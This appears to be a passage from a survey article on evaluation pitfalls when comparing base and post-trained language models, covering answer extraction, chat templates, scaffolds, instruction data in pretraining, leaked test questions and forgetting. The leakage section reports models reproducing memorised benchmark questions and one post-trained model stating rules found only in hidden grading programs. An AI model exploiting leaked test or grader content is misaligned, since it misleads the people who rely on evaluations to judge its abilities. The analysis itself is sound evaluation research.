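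Training had mostly changed where the models put their answers. Among the responses that the fixed extractor could read, 29.5% of the base models' and 66.9% of the RLVR models' contained a box. Asking for a box in the prompt only partly solved the problem, since the format share was still 79%. To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had language models read 2,720 responses without telling them which model had written each one. This gave a format share of 77%.

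The result doesn't hold for every model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe, DAPO, the format share was only 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. This base model used a box in 99% of its responses when the prompt asked for one, and the DAPO model rarely used one when the prompt did not. Before running this test, Lyu decided that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. But Lyu tested only one large pair, so it isn't clear whether size, the training recipe or the base model caused the difference.

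RLVR can also change where answers appear in a response, causing extractors to miss them. In a small trial with Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell 19 points after training when measured with the fixed extractor, but rose 5 points with another. The apparent loss came from answers that the fixed extractor couldn't parse. Among the responses it could parse, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the base model 73.8%.

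Mathematics scores were much less affected. On GSM8K and MATH-500, about 96% of the readable responses from both versions contained a boxed answer. Where there was a clear gain under the public extractors, it averaged 8.7 points, compared with 9.9 under the fixed extractor. RLVR had therefore improved the answers themselves on the kind of problem used in its training.

Lyu used new prompts and applied some answer extractors to tests they were not designed for, so 82% is not an estimate of how far published gains are inflated. The same extraction error could still affect many published gains, since 13 of 17 comparable results in 18 recent releases came from extracting answers from text. The error could not have lowered the MMLU scores of the Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 base models, because their developers did not extract those answers from free text.

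Mathematics graders can also reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, by Munjal and colleagues, compares two graders on MATH-500. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the post-trained version by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with the other. For Qwen3-8B, the base version's lead fell from 12.4 points to zero. A manual check found that one grader had rejected a correct fraction because the model used a different command to typeset it, and that both had rejected "C" where the answer key had "(C)". In this case, poor grading probably understated the post-trained models' performance.

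### Chat templates

The prompt can lower a base model's score. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen base models on MATH-500 with and without the chat template that Qwen's post-trained models use. They asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, gave no solved examples, and sampled eight responses to each problem.

| Base model | Accuracy without template | Accuracy with template | Average tokens without template | Average tokens with template |
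|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.1% | 4.6% | 1,074 | 13,229 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3% | 57.0% | 787 | 697 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.6% | 25.8% | 1,073 | 5,885 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.7% | 37.1% | 719 | 6,386 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 67.5% | 712 | 1,068 |

The template lowered every score. Qwen3-4B lost almost half its accuracy, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost nine tenths. The largest model in each family lost the least, but its score still dropped by 8 to 10 points.

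Base models tend to keep writing after they answer, and the response lengths suggest that the template lowered scores partly by making this worse for most of them. With the template, the smallest Qwen2.5 model averaged more than 13,000 tokens per response, close to the limit of 16,384, so many of its responses were probably cut off. This can't be the only cause, because Qwen2.5-7B wrote slightly less with the template and still lost 10 points.

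Lyu used a chat template for any model that came with one, including base models. The 4 points that remained after correcting for answer format may therefore include some loss from an unfamiliar prompt.

### Solved examples

Testers used to give many post-trained models solved examples too. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, the tests for Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024 mixed prompts with and without examples, but by early 2025 developers generally used none. A base model tested without examples lacks the part of the prompt that would have shown it what to do.

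Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, illustrate how large the resulting gap can be. They asked 17 models 236 open-ended questions about language, logic and literature. One question asks what the reply "Drop the lore man" means. A good answer explains that the speaker may want either to hear the backstory or to skip it. Experts scored each response from 0 to 2 against an ideal answer.

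The base version of Ministral 3 14B scored 2.5% of the available marks, and its instruction-tuned version scored 34.9%. DeepSeek's V3 base model scored 2.7%, its post-trained version 40.5%, and the reasoning model R1 49.1%. Foster and colleagues conclude that models need post-training to become expert at analysing language.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these base models rarely respond to a bare question with the requested analysis. They received no solved examples and had shorter output limits than the post-trained models. The Ministral base model also returned 22 blank responses, though excluding questions that any model left blank made little difference. Low scores under these conditions don't show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek's V3 base model could solve some AIME problems when prompted to reason first. Foster and colleagues also cite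 a 2023 study in which Hu and Levy found that language models' probabilities reflected grammatical distinctions more reliably than their answers to direct questions did. Repeating the test with a few expert answers in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the bare question.

Munjal and colleagues found the reverse on GSM8K. They gave each model 20 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@20. The table shows five of their eight pairs.

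| Model | Base, no examples | Post-trained, no examples | Base, eight examples | Post-trained, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without examples in the prompt, the base versions of the four larger models scored 27 to 33 points higher than the instruction-tuned versions, but the two were within 4 points of each other when given eight examples. Munjal and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models more dependent on examples.

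A simpler explanation is that they tested the two kinds of model differently. For base models, they started each of the 20 attempts with a different likely first token, which produced varied solutions. For post-trained models, they sampled with so little randomness that many of the 20 attempts were probably almost identical. The post-trained models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a strict data format. The base models could write freely, and a small language model picked out their answers. Any of these differences could have lowered the post-trained models' scores, and the solved examples may have helped those models with the format.

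The low scores suggest a fault in the test. Llama 3 70B's post-trained version solved only 58% of these grade-school problems in 20 attempts, yet the much smaller Gemma 3 27B solved almost all of them in Google's tests without solved examples. The results with eight solved examples are more believable and show little difference between large base and post-trained models, but most of these scores are above 90%, so a difference would be hard to see.

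Munjal and colleagues also reported that six of eight base models beat their post-trained versions on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, when the prompt included no solved examples. These figures are less reliable because the base versions of SmolLM and Llama 3 3B, two unrelated models, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. This suggests an error in compiling the results.

A test can instead match the prompt to each version. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) asked a base model to complete statements and its instruction-tuned version to answer through the chat interface. The base model scored higher on every type of fact tested and 0.116 higher overall. This shows that a user who wants a fact may get it more often from the base model, but it can't show that instruction tuning erased any facts, because the model and the prompt changed together. DeepSeek-V4-Pro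 followed a similar pattern on SimpleQA-Verified when it answered without thinking.

### Baselines in reinforcement learning research

A weak baseline is especially misleading when researchers use it to judge a new training method. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting models' scores in seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared these with scores for the same models from Qwen's reports and from a separate study designed to standardise such tests. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting model's scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had when it was better tested.

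*Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training. The standardised study measured 64.3%, and two other groups also found about 64%. *Spurious Rewards* reported a gain of 28.8 points from training with correct rewards, which would bring the model to about 78%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be about 13.5 points, less than half as large. The higher starting score matters even more for the paper's best-known claim, that rewards unrelated to the right answer also raise scores, because those gains were smaller.

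Chandak and colleagues suspected several causes, including unsuitable prompt formats, poor answer extraction, sampling settings that differed from the recommended ones, and limits on response length. Testers could fix all of these without training the model. Some of the higher baselines used solved examples while the trained models had none. They acknowledge that this is not fully fair, but argue that a method for improving reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which takes almost no effort.

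In the comments on the essay's LessWrong announcement, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a reader raised the stronger objection that a better test might also raise the trained model's score. If it added 15 points to both versions, the original gain would be correct even though both scores were too low. Chandak and colleagues agreed that researchers should retest both versions in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader proposed the more modest conclusion that these papers don't provide enough evidence for their claims. This seems right, since the essay shows that the baselines were unreliable but can't determine the true gains.

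Lyu avoids this objection by applying the same extractor to both versions' responses, but this corrects only for grading. An extractor cannot recover an answer that the base model never reached because of a poor prompt or a short output limit. In an early trial with a different prompt, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer to 45% of MMLU questions, compared with 24% for the RLVR version. The RLVR version scored 12.4 points higher under the fixed extractor, but when only readable answers were counted, the two versions were about equally accurate, at 55.8% for the base version and 56.7% for the RLVR version. Most of the gain therefore came from giving a readable answer more often.

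### Tasks that require software tools

Unfamiliar formats cause even more trouble in tasks with many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, a program called a *scaffold* runs the model's commands and returns the results. Most scaffolds use a chat template and require commands in a fixed format. A base model that could otherwise repair the software may fail because it doesn't produce commands the scaffold can run.

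*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way around this problem called Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP). Because base models are trained to continue text, ASAP presents the task as an unfinished log of commands, their results and notes on what to try next. The base model writes the next note and command, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the log. The model then continues from there, with no change to its parameters.

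ASAP gives base models two kinds of help. Each log begins with three steps from a post-trained model's attempt at the same task. These show the format and may reveal useful information, such as how the project organises its files. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps didn't contain the solution. The scaffold also gives a short hint the first time a model tries to submit without editing any code, and the first time it gets stuck repeating a command.

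The format of the log had a very large effect. Qin and colleagues tested two base models on a random sample of 100 tasks, with three attempts at each. Markdown is a simple way to format text, while XML uses labels to mark where each command and result begins and ends.

| Log format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
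| Markdown with XML labels | 33.0% | 42.0% |

Qwen3.5 was more than seven times as successful at repairing software with the best format, Markdown with XML labels, as with JSON. A test that used only JSON would have suggested that the model could hardly repair software at all. Markdown lets the model write its notes as ordinary text, and the XML labels separate the notes from the commands.

The three borrowed opening steps also raised Qwen3.5's success rate by 9 points, from 24%, and MiMo's by 14 points, from 28%. Some of that gain probably came from seeing the format and some from the other model's early progress on the task. Qin and colleagues avoided longer openings because some of them revealed parts of the solution. Replacing the openings with steps from another post-trained model changed success rates by less than 3 points, so the results don't depend much on which model wrote the openings.

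On all 500 tasks, with eight attempts at each, both post-trained models still did much better than their base versions.

| Measure | Qwen3.5 base | Qwen3.5 post-trained | MiMo base | MiMo post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Made a valid change to the code | 70.0% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
| Tested the code | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
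| Explicitly submitted the work | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Finished without any repair | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

Both base models could already carry out much of the process, and they tested their code in more than three quarters of attempts. But they were much less likely to revise it when a test failed, and MiMo's base model produced no repair in more than a third of its attempts.

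These unfinished attempts could account for some of the gap. When MiMo's base model produced a repair, it was correct about 58% of the time. If it had produced repairs as often as the post-trained version, with the same accuracy, it would have solved about 57% of the tasks, closing roughly half of the 36-point gap. For Qwen3.5, the same change would close only about 4 of the 15 points. These estimates probably overstate the effect of unfinished attempts, because a model is more likely to leave hard tasks unfinished. The rest of the gap comes from the post-trained models' repairs being correct more often, which is harder to attribute to format.

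The two versions were tested under different conditions. The post-trained models used the original scaffold, SWE-agent, without the borrowed steps or ASAP's hints that the base models received. Qin and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive and don't treat the gap as a measurement of the effect of post-training. The extra help should favour the base models, which makes the remaining gap more convincing, but a better format might raise their scores further. Changing the scaffold alone raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B base model's score from 21.9% to 33.0%.

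A further experiment suggests that ASAP brings out much of what light instruction tuning would. Qin and colleagues tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them with the ordinary scaffold. The larger Qwen3.5 model rose only from 34.2% to 37.5%, and the 9-billion-parameter one from 21.9% to 24.6%. The official post-trained version of the larger model still scored 12 points higher than the lightly tuned one, so more extensive post-training seems to add something that neither ASAP nor light tuning can. Two weaker base models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 26B, gained about 12 points each from the light tuning. ASAP may have understated what these two models could do, or the tuning may have taught them more.

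### How much of the gap remains

The fairest mathematics comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested base and RLVR models with the same prompt and grader. Without a chat template, RLVR raised Qwen3-4B's average over five tests from 26.9% to 36.9%, a gain of 10 points. Qwen3-8B gained 14 points under the same conditions. With the template, the 4B base model averaged only 16.3%, and using that score as the baseline would have made the gain look like more than 20 points. Fair testing removes about half of that apparent gain, much as it does for *Spurious Rewards* if the trained model's score is correct.

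Published mathematics gains for Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 are probably less inflated than that, because their base models were shown solved examples. Differences in prompts and grading are unlikely to explain all of their 39- and 52-point gains on MATH.

The remaining gap between base and post-trained models is much smaller on multiple-choice knowledge tests. The 4-point difference that Lyu found after correcting the grading is close to the small MMLU changes in models that answer directly. On factual recall, a base model given a suitable prompt can score higher than its post-trained version.

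For software repair, switching from JSON to the best log format would cut the gap between the base and post-trained models from about 45 points to 16 for Qwen3.5 (roughly two thirds) and from about 59 points to 32 for MiMo (a little under half). These are rough estimates that combine the results for different log formats with the post-trained models' scores on the full test, and they include the help from the borrowed steps.

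## What the base model had already been taught

Even with fair prompts and grading, a comparison can mislead if the base model was already trained on tasks like those in the test. Developers once trained base models almost entirely on ordinary text, such as web pages, books and code. Many now add instructions, questions with answers and worked solutions late in pretraining. Post-training used to supply some of this training, so it looks less effective than it would if the base model had seen only ordinary text. Leaked test questions are a separate problem, which can inflate either version's score and so make the gain from post-training look smaller or larger.

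### Instruction data in pretraining

The Chinese video company Bilibili is one of the few developers that have published matching base models with and without instruction data. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took one checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of a 1.9-billion-parameter model and continued training it in two ways. One run used only natural text, with extra books, papers and encyclopedias. The other added 7% instruction data and changed nothing else.

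| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.80 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| HumanEval | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |

The HumanEval gain is only 10 problems and could be partly chance, but the MMLU and GSM8K gains are many times their standard errors. If a post-trained version of this model scored 53% on MMLU, post-training would appear to add 9 points when measured against the first base model and less than 2 when measured against the second.

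At the batch size that Li and colleagues give for the full model, seven percent comes to about 14 billion tokens, roughly four times as many as the Olmo team used to instruction-tune its smaller Instruct model. Bilibili's instruction tuning used fewer than 100,000 examples.

The drop on HellaSwag suggests that the instruction data did not make the model better at everything. But Bilibili also released a full pair of base models, one trained without instruction data, and in that pair the instruction data appears to raise HellaSwag by 18 points. The scoring may explain the contradiction. Li and colleagues scored the released models on HellaSwag in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of the options' full text and by asking for the letter of an option, and kept the higher result. A model trained to answer with letters could gain a lot from the second method.

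A much larger model shows a similar pattern on MMLU. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that contributors trained together over the internet. They trained it on about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, then on 14.2 billion tokens of selected material in a short final phase called annealing. About 27% of the selected material was instruction data, which made up less than half a percent of all the training text. During annealing, the model's MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%. Its scores on six other tests changed by less than a point, and four of them fell.

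The chat version then scored 67.4% on MMLU, 0.3 points above the released base model and 4.9 points above the model before annealing. Neither gain is exact, because the chat model's prompt included five solved examples and the base model's had none. Instruction data may not account for all of the rise during annealing, because that phase also added mathematics and code and sharply reduced the size of each training adjustment. Li and colleagues found that a similar final phase raised scores even when it used only natural text.

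### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how widely this kind of preparation affects base models. They use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training, including adding instruction data, rewriting text as questions and answers, and choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. The model doesn't have to see any of the test's own questions, and they don't regard the practice as cheating.

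They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and split them at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

accuracy = *r* + *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*.

Here *r* is the score from random guessing, *C* is pretraining compute, and *c* is the point at which models start to beat chance. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

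They then fine-tuned every model on the same material and tested again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, so the newer models' advantage almost vanished.

| Test | How the options appear | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after shared fine-tuning |
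|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No options | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Lettered list | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Scored as plain text | 0.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge | Lettered list | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Scored as plain text | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag | Lettered list | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Scored as plain text | 1.2 | – |

The plain-text rows of the table are the best evidence about what the newer models had learned. If these models knew more facts or had memorised the questions, they should have done better in both formats, but their advantage was almost entirely in choosing from a lettered list. Covenant-72B also fits this pattern. Its MMLU score rose during annealing, while its results on ARC and HellaSwag, which testers usually score as plain text, hardly changed.

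Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning only the older models. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher than their original versions on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the real advantage of newer models.

The adjustment worked less well on harder tests. It reduced the newer models' advantage from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 points on the hardest MATH problems. Both remaining advantages were statistically significant. One reason may be that the fine-tuning questions mostly had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining advantage was no longer significant. Newer models may still have been better at these tests for other reasons.

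The same pattern appeared in 36 chat and instruction-tuned models. Newer models scored 6.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K, but these gaps shrank to 0.1 and 2.7 after all the models received the same fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers in early 2023 tuned chat models for human preference and paid little attention to benchmarks. Since then, both pretraining and post-training have come to include practice for the tests. Two developers could give their models the same practice but report very different gains from post-training, because one included it in pretraining and the other in post-training.

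### Fine-tuning both versions before testing them

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this adjustment into a general method. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's training questions, chose the best version using a separate set of questions, and tested it. With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

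If unequal practice distorts scores, equal practice should make different benchmarks rank models more similarly. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

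Applied to a base and post-trained pair, the method would compare

adjusted gain = (post-trained score after shared fine-tuning) − (base score after shared fine-tuning).

If the ordinary gain is 15 points and the adjusted gain is 1, post-training mostly gave the model practice that it could also get from a modest amount of task data. If the adjusted gain is 12, post-training probably added something that such data can't easily replace.

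Zhang and colleagues' rankings for NQ-Open, a test of short factual questions, include 24 such pairs, although comparing them was not the study's aim. Before fine-tuning, the two versions of a model were typically 10 or 11 places apart, and the base version ranked higher in 18 pairs. Gemma 2 9B ranked 1st as a base model and 17th after instruction tuning. After both versions received the same fine-tuning, they were typically 3 places apart, and the two Gemma versions ranked 1st and 2nd. A little fine-tuning therefore recovered much of the instruction-tuned models' apparent loss of factual knowledge. The base version still ranked higher in 22 of the 24 pairs, which suggests a small lasting loss, though many of the differences in rank are too small to be meaningful.

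The method estimates what a model could do after further training, while an ordinary test measures what it does now, which is what most users care about. It also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning a thinking model on short answers could weaken the long reasoning that post-training had taught, which would make the adjusted gain too low.

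### Leaked test questions

Practice on similar questions teaches a skill that may carry over to new ones, but a model that has seen the test itself may only be recalling answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four recent base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then removed the usual stopping points so that it would keep writing after its answer. Some models continued with further questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of these appeared in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from Baidu reproduced a coding problem, including the misspelling "examble".

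The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any options and the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing. It then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. The table shows six of the 20 tests and the averages for all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
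| HumanEval, share leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA, share leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, share leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA, share leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU, share leaked | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500, share leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average score** | **77.95** | **79.86** | **80.01** | **85.17** |
| **Average with leaked questions marked wrong** | **76.48** | **78.55** | **75.03** | **68.55** |

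ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the corrected scores are a lower limit, because they assume that a model would have failed every question it had memorised. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%, yet it solved about 86% of the questions that the test did not flag as memorised. It is therefore very unlikely that ERNIE could really solve only 17% of the problems, unless it had also memorised many of the unflagged questions.

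GPQA gives a better idea of how much a leak can help. ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models, which had no detected leaks, scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest, the leak raised ERNIE's score by roughly 9 points, to 59%.

Some matches are also false positives. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model can often write the second after seeing the first. WinoGrande alone accounts for more than a third of the points that the DeepSeek and Hy3 models lost. A model may also have memorised questions without reproducing them in this experiment, so a result of zero doesn't prove that its training data was free of test questions.

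Leaks may also enter during post-training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained model, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out with software tools. An automatic judge found that on 9 of 63 tasks the model stated rules that were in the hidden grading programs but not in its instructions. The previous version, Kimi K3, did so on one task. The researchers did not test the base models, so the rules could have entered during pretraining or post-training.

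An example shows why the stage at which questions leak matters. Suppose a base model can solve 60 of 100 questions without help and its post-trained version can solve 75, a true gain of 15 points. Now suppose 40 typical questions leak.

| Where the leak has an effect | Base score | Post-trained score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Both versions recall the answers | 76 | 85 | 9 |
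| Only the post-trained version recalls them | 60 | 85 | 25 |

The last row could arise if the questions leaked during post-training, or if they leaked during pretraining but the model recalled the answers only after post-training changed how it responds. Researchers have proposed the second explanation for a strange result from reinforcement learning.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the papers whose baselines Chandak and colleagues questioned, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding the model just for putting an answer in a box also helped. According to a later review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

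The gain from random rewards would be only 6 or 7 points over the higher baseline that other groups found, if the final score was right. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) traced part of the difference to the chat template, and found that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the template. Answer format is a less likely explanation, since Lyu found that it mattered little in mathematics.

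*Spurious Rewards* attributed the remaining gain to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit were a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 2% could rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% could rise all the way to 100%. Clipping therefore restricts unusual choices more than common ones, so random rewards could reinforce the responses the model already favors. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which may help it solve problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It calculates that the effect of clipping is too small, and argues that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

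Wu and colleagues argue instead that the model had memorised the test. They showed models the first 60% of each problem and checked how often the models wrote the rest exactly.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could do neither on tests published after its release, which is strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into its training data. To see whether the leak explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on these with correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards produced no reliable gain. *Spurious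 Rewards Paradox* (2026) later found that Qwen3-8B improved when trained with incorrect rewards, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B did not. The study also attributes the gains to memorised answers.

Leaks can't explain every such gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Checkpoints from ordinary pretraining gained little, but some runs that started from mid-training checkpoints gained a lot. To test whether better practice answers caused the difference, the researchers took one checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When both used the later checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the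 later one gained 13.7.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem step by step. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. Random rewards seem to have strengthened a way of working that the instruction already prompted. The best runs exaggerate the effect, since the average gains were much smaller. Choosing the best runs also requires knowing which answers are correct.

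These studies used different models, prompts and tests, and *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause is still unsettled. Memorisation probably explains much of the Qwen result on MATH-500, while the OLMo result points to skills learned in mid-training. In both cases, a higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the rewards taught the model any mathematics.

Mid-training can shrink the measured gain from post-training by raising the base score, but it can also prepare a model to learn much more from post-training. In Mao and colleagues' OLMo experiments, two checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. With correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

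## Whether stable averages hide lost knowledge

GPT-4's exam results showed that a stable average can hide many changed answers. Suppose a base model and its post-trained version each answer 70 of 100 factual questions correctly. They might be the same 70 questions, or post-training might have cost the model 12 correct answers and gained it 12 others:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
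| **Right before** | 58 | 12 |
| **Wrong before** | 12 | 18 |

Given the two averages, anywhere from 0 to 60 answers could have changed. The 12 new answers don't help a user who needs one of the 12 lost ones.

### Counting losses and gains

Harmon and colleagues, in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models' answers to each question before and after further training. They call a change from right to wrong *forgetting* and a change from wrong to right *backward transfer*. For *N* questions,

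*F* = (number right before and wrong after) / *N*,

*BT* = (number wrong before and right after) / *N*.

The change in accuracy is *BT* − *F*. In the example above, both are 12%, so accuracy doesn't change.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterward. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. Each lucky guess then comes with *k* − 1 unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy *a* has guessed correctly on (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions. If accuracy after training is *b*, the forgetting expected from chance is

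*F*<sub>chance</sub> = (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*).

Corrected forgetting is *F* − *F*<sub>chance</sub>, or zero if the difference is negative. The formula for chance gains gives the same value as *F*<sub>chance</sub>, so the correction normally lowers forgetting and backward transfer by the same amount.

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no answers change from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%. The model guessed correctly on 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the questions before training. Multiplying this by the 30% it gets wrong after training gives a correction of 2 points, so corrected forgetting is 8%. Harmon and colleagues give "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match their formula.

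The correction can also be too small, because it treats the guesses before and after training as independent. A model is likely to guess on many of the same questions both times. Suppose its knowledge doesn't change and its accuracy stays at 80%. It would guess on 26.7% of the questions, and on 5% of all questions it would guess right before training and wrong after. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so it would wrongly count almost 4% of the questions as forgotten.

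Two checks suggest that this error is usually smaller in practice. INTELLECT-2, a further-trained version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B, performs almost the same as QwQ, and its corrected forgetting and backward transfer were only 1.3% and 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues also ran each test at least three times, and the overall pattern stayed the same when they counted only changes that were consistent across pairs of runs.

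### Losses and gains by subject

Harmon and colleagues studied nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sub-benchmarks. Some pairs consist of two base models or two post-trained models, but many consist of a base model and its post-trained version. The table shows three of these. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and QwQ-32B come from the same base model. All figures are percentages of questions, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

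| Subject group | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, lost | Gained | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, lost | Gained | QwQ-32B, lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, written answers | 1.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 1.1 | 54.8 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
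| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
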